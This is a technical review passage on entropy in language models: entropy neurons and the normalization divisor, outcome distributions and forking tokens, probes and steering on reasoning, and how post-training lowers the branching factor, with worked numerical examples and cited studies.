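1. Without the neuron, the vector is (4, 2, 1, 2). The squares add up to 25, so the root mean square is 2.5.
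2. The logits are 4, 2 and 1. The probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%, and D1 is 1.69.
3. The neuron adds 8 to the fourth number, which makes the vector (4, 2, 1, 10). The squares now add up to 121, and the root mean square is 5.5.
4. The logits fall to 1.82, 0.91 and 0.45. The probabilities are 60%, 24% and 15%, and D1 is 2.55.

The ranking is the same, and the new distribution is exactly what the old logits would give at a temperature of 2.2. In real models the match is only approximate, because the neuron's output also has a small direct effect on the logits. GPT-2's normalization also adds a fixed bias after the division, and the bias doesn't shrink, so two tokens with nearly equal logits could swap places.

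### How Stolfo and colleagues found them

Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons of this kind in 2023, and Gurnee and colleagues named them in 2024. To find them in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer for neurons with two properties. The first was large output weights, which training penalizes, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. The second was low variance, across the vocabulary, in how closely the neuron's output weights align with each token's row of the unembedding matrix. When that variance is close to zero, the neuron adds roughly the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels it out.

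GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, yet about a dozen directions in its 768-dimensional input space have almost no effect on the logits. This is surprising because a model with far more logits than dimensions would be expected to use every dimension. The entropy neurons' output lay almost entirely within these ignored directions. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, may help produce such directions. Of two otherwise identical small Pythia models, the one trained with dropout had the more clearly ignored directions.

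An ablation experiment tested whether the normalization was responsible. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the surprisal of the actual next token, averaged over 25,600 tokens. This is the total effect. They then repeated the replacement but kept the normalization's divisor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. The share that runs through normalization is

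1 − direct effect / total effect

In the three-token model, removing the neuron's contribution of 8 while keeping the divisor at 5.5 would not change any of the logits, so the share would be 100%.

In GPT-2 Small, the two effects differed substantially for the six entropy neurons but did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The share of the effect that came through the divisor was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. This figure is not strictly a share, because the two effects are averages of absolute changes, and it could be negative if the direct effect worked against the normalization.

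The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to work as a hedge. In one text, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the surprisal of the real next token. When the model is right, the neuron makes its prediction slightly worse. The neuron is especially active in repeated text. The researchers gave the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, so the second half was easy to predict. Limiting the neuron to its average activation from the first half cut the entropy in the second half by up to 70%. The reduction was up to 20% for six-token phrases that recur in ordinary text.

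Part of the signal comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When the researchers disabled three of them, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level in the first half.

### Token-frequency neurons

The same paper also describes token-frequency neurons, which change entropy by acting directly on the logits. When a model is very uncertain, its distribution tends to resemble the token frequencies in its training text. A token-frequency neuron moves the distribution towards or away from those frequencies by adding to each logit an amount proportional to the logarithm of the token's frequency.

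This can change the ranking. Suppose "a" is ten times as common as "b" in the training text, and "b" leads by a logit gap of 1. Adding half of each token's log frequency to its logit shifts the gap by 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, so "a" leads by 0.15. An entropy neuron that acted only through the normalization could narrow the lead of "b" but not reverse it.

Stolfo and colleagues found token-frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models. One neuron in Pythia 410M brought the model's output distribution closer to the token frequencies in the training data by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Suppressing common tokens can have this effect if the model otherwise predicts them more often than they occur. Two later studies looked at neurons with a disproportionate influence on rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that these neurons emerge in distinct phases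 during training, and *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports that they are active together although they are scattered across the layer.

### Later tests and newer models

The most direct check on the mechanism is to remove the normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, one normalization step at a time, and retrained the models briefly after each change. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium raised the loss in the original model but had no effect on it after these changes. Retraining alone weakened these neurons but didn't disable them.

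Average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, or from about 17 effective tokens to 13, and the model became overconfident. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this, because the other components also received inputs that varied more in size. The final normalization also constrains scale during training. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) shows that without it, the usual training objective pushes the last vector to grow, and the logits can grow with it.

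Newer open models have the same mechanism. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream instead of single neurons. Removing one direction that the unembedding matrix largely ignores lowered the entropy, but by much less when they froze the divisor. Other directions in the ignored region had almost no effect on entropy, so the region probably has other uses too.

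In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied six open models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks where the answer depends on a supplied document. They selected the last-layer neurons with the lowest variance in their effect on the logits. Finding such neurons proves little, because every model has some with the lowest variance. But in the three models where they tested ablation, ablating 30 of these neurons consistently lowered entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons hardly changed it.

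In these tasks, induction heads lowered entropy by helping the model copy the right answer, but they also raised it by activating entropy neurons. The model can therefore seem less certain of a correct answer taken from the document than it otherwise would. Kuleshova and colleagues correct for this by multiplying a response's entropy by a factor that is low when the induction heads are active. On short conversational questions, the correction only raised the AUC for separating right from wrong answers from 0.79 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B and left it at 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were larger on most of the longer tasks.

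Entropy neurons don't obviously explain why assistants are more confident than the base models they come from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training, but those neurons could still activate differently. The largest model in any of these studies has 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for much larger models is indirect.

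### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

Since entropy neurons respond to copying, they might also influence whether a model copies a false statement. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, produce "France" from its stored knowledge, or continue with something else.

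Ablating the entropy neurons in five models, up to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, changed the source of the answer for only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. Even so, at least 91% of random groups of neurons of the same size changed it less often when ablated. The researchers conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt.

The detailed results support a narrower claim. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the prompt's false statement after the ablation, with the average for random neurons in brackets:

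| Model | Answers that had matched stored knowledge | Answers that had matched neither source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

In three of the five models, ablating entropy neurons switched the answer from "France" to "Italy" less often than ablating random neurons did. Most of the extra copying came from answers that had matched neither source.

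A change of scale alone also can't explain these switches, at least in Llama and Mistral, whose normalization adds no bias. Tighidet and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which token that is. The neurons' small direct effects on particular logits must have caused the switches. In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons didn't have unusually large weights, so they may be a different kind of neuron from those in GPT-2.

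### The curvature of a model's representations

Entropy is also related to the path that a model's vectors take from one token to the next. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, treat one layer's vectors at successive tokens as points on a path. The curvature at a point is the angle between one step and the next, so it is 0° where the path is straight and 90° at a right-angled turn. They average the last three angles before each prediction. They hypothesize that a straight path is easier to extrapolate and should therefore go with lower entropy.

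The correlation was positive but weak, peaking at about 0.15 in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, so curvature accounts for about 2% of the variation in next-token entropy. The vectors' lengths and the distances between them were weaker predictors in the layers where the path was straightest.

To test for a causal link, the researchers nudged the vector at one token in a middle layer by a fifth of the length of its next step. They tried 300 nudges per token and compared the changes in curvature with the changes in entropy. The two were not reliably related when the nudges were in arbitrary directions or in the directions where the model's vectors vary most in general. They were related when the nudges were along the text's own recent path, most strongly in the plane of the last two steps. This is good evidence that those directions affect entropy, but weaker evidence that curvature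 itself does, because each nudge also changes the information in the vector.

King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models with an added penalty or reward for curvature. The models with straighter paths had slightly lower entropy on all three test sets, and the models with more curved paths had higher entropy on two of them. Predictive performance stayed about the same. They compared the models only on sentences where the training had changed the curvature as intended.

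Curvature differs from the scale effect, since multiplying every vector by the same number leaves the angles between them unchanged. But the study measured the output by its entropy, so its results don't show whether the nudges changed the order of the candidates or only how far apart they were.

### Telling a change of scale from a change of preference

Suppose D1 in the three-token model rises from 1.69 to 2.55. The entropy neuron is one possible cause, but changes in the support for "a" and "b" can produce the same number:

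| Case | Logits of "a", "b", "c" | Gap between "a" and "b" | Gap between "b" and "c" | Divisor | D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 2, 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 1.69 |
| Larger scale | 1.82, 0.91, 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 2.55 |
| Less support for "a" | 2.58, 2, 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Support moves to "b" | 2, 2.58, 1 | −0.58 | 1.58 | 2.5 | 2.55 |

We can identify only the last case from the ranking. The gap between "a" and "b" shrinks both when the scale grows and when "a" loses support, so we need a second gap to distinguish those two cases. A change of scale divides every gap by the same factor, here 2.2.

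If only two options matter, there is a single gap, and a researcher has to look inside the model. The divisor comes from the vector just before the final normalization. Multiplying the new gap by the new divisor and dividing by the old one shows what the gap would have been at the original scale. For the larger scale, this gives 0.91 × 5.5 / 2.5, or 2.00, the original gap. When "a" has lost support, the gap stays at 0.58. (In a model like GPT-2, the researcher would first subtract the part of the gap that comes from the bias.)

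Increasing the vector's norm isn't enough by itself to change the logits. Doubling all four numbers in the original vector doubles the norm, but every logit stays the same because the support for each token doubles along with the divisor.

A change of scale still matters if the software samples its answers. In the example, "b" would appear in 24% of runs instead of 11%, even though the model's comparison of "a" and "b" has not changed.

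Scale could also explain part of the high entropy in the investment experiment, where a tie between two labels can account for only 0.69 of the 1.4 nats. If the two labels are tied and 150,000 other tokens share 0.5% of the probability equally, the entropy is 0.78 nats. Increasing the divisor by 17% keeps the labels tied but raises the other tokens' share to 5% and the entropy to 1.45 nats. Recording the divisor after each patch would show whether this happened.

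## Uncertainty at the token and uncertainty about the outcome

A model that writes out its reasoning usually reaches the decision token with an effective number of options close to 1, because the text it has already written contains the conclusion. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about the British head of state. If the reasoning includes "The current year is 2021", the answer will almost certainly be Queen Elizabeth, and if it includes "2024", the answer will be King Charles. Writing the year in effect decides the answer, so the entropy at the answer token doesn't measure how uncertain the outcome was at the start.

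### The outcome distribution

To measure that earlier uncertainty, a researcher can continue the text many times from one position and record the final answers. Their probabilities are the outcome distribution at that position. If p(w) is the probability of the next token w, and o(w) is the distribution of final answers among continuations that begin with w, the outcome distribution is

o = Σ p(w) o(w)

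Its entropy measures uncertainty about the outcome, and the exponential of that entropy is an effective number of outcomes. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either year, the year fixes the answer, and no other word makes a difference:

| Text so far | Next token | Effective next tokens | Effective outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current year | "is" (99%) or "was" (1%) | 1.06 | 2.00 |
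| The current year is | "2021" or "2024" (50% each) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The current year is 2024. | "So", "Thus", "Hence" or "Therefore" (25% each) | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| (...) the head of state is | "King" (almost 100%) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the next token is almost certain but the outcome is an even split. In the third row, the model has four equally likely ways to begin the next sentence, and all of them lead to King Charles.

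A token's contribution to the outcome is the average fall in outcome entropy when the model produces it:

information = H(o) − Σ p(w) H(o(w))

This is the mutual information between the next token and the final answer. It is 0.693 nats for the year and 0 for every other token in the table. It can't exceed the entropy of the next token, so a token with low entropy reduces uncertainty about the answer only slightly on average. High token entropy allows a large reduction but doesn't guarantee one. Over a whole text, the reductions add up, on average, to the outcome entropy at the start.

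Small risks also add up over a text. If the model has a 1% chance at each of 100 positions of producing a token that changes the answer, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

### Forking tokens

Bigelow and colleagues call a token a forking token if replacing it with another probable token leads to a very different outcome. To find such tokens, they first had GPT-3.5 write one answer, called the base path, to each question. At every position on the path, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and had the model continue 30 times from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The whole procedure used about a million tokens per question, so they limited the study to 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

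They then looked for sudden changes in the outcome distribution along the base path. They reduced the distribution at each position to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start, and fitted a statistical model that divides the resulting curve into straight segments. They counted a question as having a change point if the data favoured at least one break over none by a factor of more than 9. Reducing the distribution to a distance can hide forks. If three answers are equally likely at the start, certainty about the first answer and certainty about the second are equally far from the start, so a switch between them wouldn't change the distance.

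One question required the model to identify an American actress. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token. There the model wrote "Mia", and almost all the probability shifted to Mia Sara. If it had written "Robin" instead, the outcome distribution would have been completely different. The model's confidence in its answer was about 40% at the first token and almost 100% at the last.

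Some forks were at minor tokens rather than at obvious places such as names. In an arithmetic problem about electricity use, the model had written "weekly consumption" and could continue with an opening bracket or the word "by". The bracket only introduced a detail that the answer didn't need, but the most common final answer was 3,528 dollars after the bracket and 504 dollars after "by". Both were wrong, though the right answer, 21, had been the most likely outcome at the start.

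In a physics question, the fork was at the answer itself. The model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29% as the first digit of an acceleration, and that digit determined which option it chose. Three of the tasks had many change points near the end of the response, so the text before an answer token doesn't always settle the answer.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a run finishes without producing a token that would greatly change the outcome distribution. When there are two possible answers, their threshold for a large change is a shift of about 42 percentage points.

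| Task | Questions with a change point | Average chance of no large switch |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Algebra, multiple choice | 30% | 33% |
| School arithmetic | 27% | 18% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 26% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 27% |

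The coin task had no sudden changes, but only a 20% chance of avoiding a large switch. Many small risks could explain this. If 31 tokens each have a 5% chance of switching the answer, the chance that none of them does is about 20%, and no single token produces a visible jump.

The method may exaggerate how abruptly outcomes change because it weights each sampled continuation by its probability. That is reasonable if the samples cover most of the probable texts, but 30 samples of a long answer cover almost none of them. A continuation whose log-probability is 3 nats higher than another's counts about 20 times as much, so one or two samples could dominate the estimate. The figures also come from GPT-3.5, an old model, and may not apply to models trained in long reasoning.

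### High-entropy tokens in reasoning

Measuring outcomes takes so much computation that many researchers use token entropy to find forks instead. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy at over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats, or 1.96 effective options, and the researchers called these forking tokens.

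Tokens with the highest average entropy were often connecting words, such as "wait", "however" and "thus", or words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Those with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Lowering the temperature only at high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the other positions.

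Wang and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each solution and training makes successful ones more likely. They compared learning from every token with learning from only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. Using only the high-entropy tokens raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 66.6% to 70.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters and from 61.4% to 64.4% for one with 14 billion, but made almost no difference for one with 8 billion. Training the smallest model on only the other 80% gave much worse results. Using only the high-entropy tokens also worked better for a Llama model, but the researchers found that result less convincing because both methods led to poor scores.

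With a softmax, raising the logit of a token with probability p by a small amount raises its log-probability by (1 − p) times that amount, so training changes little where a token is already almost certain. This helps explain why the low-entropy tokens were nearly useless on their own, but not why leaving them out improved the larger models.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly confirms this. It compared each token's log-probability in mathematical text before and after reinforcement learning, and found a rank correlation of 0.95 between the size of the change and the token's entropy. The softmax also explains part of this correlation. If training widens a logit gap by 1 in favour of the token that appears, the token's log-probability rises about 600 times as much when its probability starts at 50% as when it starts at 99.9%.

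Neither result shows that the high-entropy tokens determine the final answer, and most of them can't determine it. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so its entropy is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. In a response of 10,000 tokens, the 2,000 tokens above the threshold have a combined entropy of at least 1,344 nats. On average, at most about 0.5% of that entropy can be uncertainty about the answer. The rest is uncertainty about the wording, or about which method to use when several lead to the same answer.

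Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate some of these uses with the chain rule. They divide the vocabulary into "scaffold", which is connecting words and formatting, and "content", which is everything else. They then split token entropy into uncertainty about whether the next token is scaffold, which scaffold token it is if so, and which content token it is if not. One of their constructed examples compares two positions. The first, where the model might write any of several connecting words, has the higher total entropy but a content entropy of only 0.08 nats. The second, in the middle of a calculation, has a content entropy of 1.34 nats. Ranking by total entropy would wrongly pick the first position as a fork in the calculation.

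The scaffold accounted for 26% to 41% of the high-entropy positions in models trained further on mathematics or on a stronger model's reasoning, and at most 3% in GPT-2 and Pythia. Connecting words can still influence the reasoning, since "wait" and "so" lead to different sentences. In one reasoning model, the connecting word influenced the next content token, with mutual information of 0.81 nats between them. That token may or may not affect the answer.

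Other methods find different forks. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that near-synonyms such as "company" and "company's" can produce high entropy without any real choice, and tests candidate forks by substituting tokens and continuing the text. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found forks mainly at variables, digits and operators such as "x", "=" and "+". On one set of AIME problems, 83% of the forks occurred during or just after a key step.

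A rise in entropy may be a better signal of a decision than its level. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, note that entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, while the model works out the consequences. They took solutions to mathematics problems, cut each at five positions with the largest rises in entropy and five with the smallest, and continued the text 16 times from each cut. Continuations from the large rises reached more varied conclusions. This supports using entropy to choose where to resample, but resampling is still needed to show whether a position was a fork.

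### Where a small model departs from a large one

To find important tokens, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, compared the next tokens that a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a related 32-billion-parameter model would produce at each position in 7.6 million tokens of the larger model's text. The two differed at only 11% of positions. For each difference, the larger model continued the sentence from both tokens, and a third model judged whether the meaning or logic had changed. The researchers call the positions where it had changed divergent, and these made up 4.9% of all positions. A typical harmless difference was "let us" instead of "let's".

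The small model's mean entropy was 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as at the others. But the others include the 89% of positions where the two models agreed, many of which were probably easy to predict. The ratio therefore doesn't show how well entropy distinguishes a divergent token from a harmless difference in wording, which is the harder task. Divergent tokens are also so rare that even if all of them were among the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, about three quarters of that group would not be divergent.

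Fu and colleagues used the small model's logits as one input to a program that decides when to consult the large model. The large model produced about 13% of the tokens, and the combination was 4.6 times as accurate on AIME problems as the small model alone. The program also used the token's identity and the small model's internal vectors, so the improvement can't be attributed to entropy alone. Its training labels concern the meaning of the sentence in progress, which can change without changing the final answer.

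### Continuous thoughts and the commitment point

Some models reason in vectors instead of words, so they have no intermediate tokens to resample. In *Lapras*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason this way when answering questions about time series, such as heart recordings. Each model produces six vectors, called "continuous thoughts", and then writes only the answer.

The researchers applied the logit lens to each thought. They averaged the six entropies in bits and raised 2 to the power of the average, which gave about 22 effective candidates per thought, the geometric mean of the six D1 values. On the same question, a version that reasoned in words had low entropy at nearly all of its 140 steps. The researchers defined the commitment point as the first answer token whose leading candidate has a probability of at least 0.95. With continuous thoughts, the model reached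 this point at the first answer token.

The comparison is less informative than it looks. By definition, the commitment point can't fall among the continuous thoughts, so it can't come before the first answer token. The published algorithm counts every token of the written reasoning as an answer token, so a predictable word early in the reasoning would qualify as the commitment point even if the final answer were still highly uncertain. The model never has to choose between the 22 candidate tokens, and they could be 22 ways to describe the same pattern. All these figures come from a single example.

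A separate test in *Lapras* comes closer to measuring uncertainty about the outcome, because it tracked the probabilities of the possible answers at each step. In the five examples shown, one per task, the model that reasoned in words gave nearly all the probability to one answer from the first step, while the model with continuous thoughts kept giving a second answer appreciable probability until near the end. These examples suggest a difference but don't establish how common it is.

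Even a readable thought may have little influence on the text that follows. In *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, Huang and Qi (2026) identified task information in continuous thoughts. But steering those thoughts changed the later text much less than steering written reasoning did, even when both interventions moved the vectors by comparable amounts.

### Answers that are readable early

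Several studies in 2026 trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal vectors before the model finished reasoning. The groups of vectors that separated at the turn boundary in the investment prompts are related evidence, though nobody trained a probe on them.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applied probes before the model had written any reasoning. Across five models with up to 9 billion parameters, the ranking scores were at least 0.98 for questions about anachronisms and for social questions, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, the task on which written reasoning improved the answers most. Probes seem able to read an answer at the start mainly when the model could have given it without reasoning.

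*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The paper compared three ways to predict the final answer from part of the reasoning: a probe, a forced answer (stopping the reasoning and asking the model to choose) and another language model that read only the text. On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed a conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three began much closer to chance and improved gradually.

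The researchers call the MMLU reasoning "performative" because the models kept producing steps after the answer was predictable. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The probe's prediction had almost always shifted substantially in responses that contained backtracking or a sudden realization, so some of the written hesitation did reflect a change inside the model.

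*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of reasoning and found that a model typically went from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. This "commitment boundary" concerns the answer, unlike the commitment point in *Lapras*, which concerns a token.

However, a forced answer shows what the model would choose now, while the outcome distribution shows where its reasoning is likely to lead. Suppose a model has to multiply two five-digit numbers. A forced answer before it has done any of the work would be little better than a guess, so its entropy would be high. But if the model nearly always multiplies correctly when it does the work, almost every continuation will reach the same product, and the effective number of outcomes will be close to 1.

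### Readable and settled answers

A correct prediction from a probe doesn't show that the answer is settled either. If 70% of continuations would end in "a" and 30% in "b", a probe that predicts "a" will be right 70% of the time, although the outcome is still open. A probe may also fail when the outcome is settled, as in the multiplication example, where it may be unable to read the product.

Another difficulty is that a probe could pick up the candidate the model is about to name instead of its eventual answer (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*). Reasoning often mentions several candidates, and just before the model names one, its vector must contain the information needed to write that name.

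Researchers separated uncertainty about the next token from uncertainty about the outcome using puzzles with several candidate answers. They chose positions where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate and hadn't yet named the right one, then trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-name probe was right 97% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing, and the final-answer probe was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. Near the end of the reasoning, the final answer could be read only at chance level 16 tokens before the model stated it, but 86% of the time one token before.

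The result did not hold in another setting. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, its final answer was much easier to read than the next option it would mention, and was readable even before the model had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the right answer 12% of the time, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than the correct one. The two settings differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, so Han and colleagues can't tell which difference mattered. They tried a matched comparison, but it failed because some probes did not train properly.

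The MMLU result makes it hard to dismiss early readability as a side effect of the next few words. It doesn't show whether the answer is settled at that point, which can be tested by continuing the text many times from there. If a probe reads "a" and 99 of 100 continuations end in "a", the answer is settled for practical purposes, but if only 70 do, the probe has detected only a tendency toward "a".

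### What steering adds

An answer might also be settled in the stronger sense that it persists when someone interferes with the model. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3.2 3B in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* For a chosen answer, they averaged the model's vectors over 500 responses that ended in it and, separately, over 500 that did not, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. They added this vector from each position onwards, counted how many of ten continuations reached the chosen answer, and compared the result with the normal rate.

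In one problem, a book sells at a 3% profit, but the model concluded that it sells at a 3% loss. The outcome distribution shifted sharply when the model wrote the word "loss" in the middle of its reasoning. Steering towards the right answer was fairly successful up to that token, but the success rate then fell almost to zero. Across positions, steering success and the normal probability of the chosen answer correlated at 0.57 on logarithmic scales.

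Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is uncertain. However, they correlated steering success with the probability of one answer, not with the entropy of the outcome distribution, and the two can differ. When an answer already has a probability of 90%, little uncertainty remains, but steering can also raise that probability by only 10 percentage points. Steering may fail after "loss" simply because the later text has to stay consistent with that word. The researchers analyzed steering on only four problems, which they chose because the model was uncertain about them.

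They also trained a probe to predict the whole outcome distribution from the model's vector at a token, using ten algebra problems. Its predictions had an average KL divergence of 0.11 from the distributions measured by resampling, compared with 0.19 for a probe that used a different model's vectors for the same text and 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, but the model's own vectors added some. If this works on new problems, estimating outcome distributions would take much less computation. They tested the probe only on other tokens from the same problems, and neighbouring tokens often have nearly the same outcome distribution.

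*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) intervened by erasing the direction associated with the answer token from the model's vectors. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 38% of cases for models with 7 billion parameters and 55% for one with 32 billion. The direction clearly affects the answer, but the model may also need it to write the answer token, so erasing it could disrupt how the model writes an answer without changing the decision behind it.

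Han and colleagues had less success with steering. As a check, they tried to change the answer at the position where Qwen3.5-4B was about to write it, and failed in all 400 cases. Since steering couldn't change the answer even there, failing to change it from an earlier position wouldn't show that the answer was already settled. They therefore drew no conclusion from steering.

In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers replaced the vector just before one candidate's name with the one just before another's. The model then wrote the other name in the middle of its reasoning 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, versus 0.3% without any replacement. These puzzles state all the necessary facts in the prompt, and the model normally solves 99% of them, so it had a good chance to recover. The same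 replacement might have a larger effect on the investment prompts that set no deadline, where no stated fact makes one option correct.

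## The effective number of options before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example replies, then usually apply reinforcement learning or preference tuning, which trains it to favour the better of two replies. The assistant generally has a much lower effective number of options than the base model. The drop may come from firmer preferences or from a narrow learned style in which nearly every reply opens the same way.

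### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the change with a branching factor. They treat all the responses a model could write as a tree that forks at every token. If H is the entropy of the distribution over whole responses of N tokens, there are exp(H) effective responses. A regular tree with B branches at every fork has B^N endpoints. Setting the two equal gives

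B = exp(H / N)

By the chain rule, H is the sum of the next-token entropies, averaged over the texts the model would write. So the branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token.

To estimate the effective number of options, the researchers sampled 50 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1. They averaged the next-token entropies within each short response, but for long responses they averaged the surprisals of the tokens instead, which takes less memory and gives nearly the same result. They then averaged over the responses and took the exponential of that average.

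They sampled only from the smallest set of top tokens that holds at least 90% of the probability. A choice of 92% to 8% therefore counts as certain, with one effective option instead of 1.32. The estimate also rose as they drew more samples, so they advise treating the absolute values as lower bounds.

Yang and colleagues call the branching factor "token-invariant". Dividing by N makes it describe a typical step, whatever the length of the text. It still depends on the tokenizer, as they acknowledge. If a model always has nine equally likely next words, the branching factor is 9 when each word is one token and 3 when each word is two tokens.

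They compare model families by the ratio of the base model's branching factor to the assistant's. This ratio still depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although they use it on the grounds that the tokenizer cancels out. If the base model has nine equally likely next words and the assistant has four, the ratio is 9/4, or 2.25, with one token per word and 3/2, or 1.5, with two. The ratio of the entropies is 1.58 in both cases, so it would be a safer comparison.

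### Base models and assistants

In Llama models, post-training typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of a response, it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. Post-training made more difference than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

Sampling settings matter less when fewer options are left. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the worst of four settings lowered the base model Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 78% to 63.5%, but lowered its assistant version's accuracy only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The gap was smaller for a model with 8 billion parameters, whose base version lost 17 points and whose assistant version lost 12.5.

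The branching factor also tended to fall as a response went on, even when the prompt was a random string. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again, in both base models and assistants. They conclude that models tend to narrow their options as they condition on their own text, and that post-training sets the level of the branching factor and makes its early fall steeper.

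Chain-of-thought reasoning might lower the branching factor only because it makes responses longer. In a comparison at equal lengths on MMLU, Llama models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had a lower branching factor than ordinary Llama assistants at every length, including the shortest. Length can't explain that difference, but the models also had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

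The differences were small in a separate test at a temperature of 0.6. The branching factor was 1.23 for both reasoning models, 1.28 and 1.31 for the assistants, and 1.31 and 1.35 for the base models. Yang and colleagues describe the branching factor as a strong predictor of how much accuracy varies between samples. That holds among models of the same size, but the smaller reasoning model's accuracy varied almost twice as much as the larger one's (a standard deviation of 27.1 against 14.3), even though their branching factors were the same.

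### Firmer preferences or a narrower style

Suppose a base model has eight equally likely ways to phrase a reply and, independently, two equally likely answers:

| Model | Effective phrasings | Effective answers | Effective replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Assistant with a narrower style | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Assistant with a firm preference | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Post-training halves the total in both cases, so the total can't show which change occurred.

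Yang and colleagues favour the explanation that post-training steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", which lead to low-entropy continuations the base model already had. To test this, they had the base model Llama-3-70B write responses, with a smaller assistant supplying one word whenever the base model's most probable token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the response. The base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on general requests and more slowly on MMLU questions.

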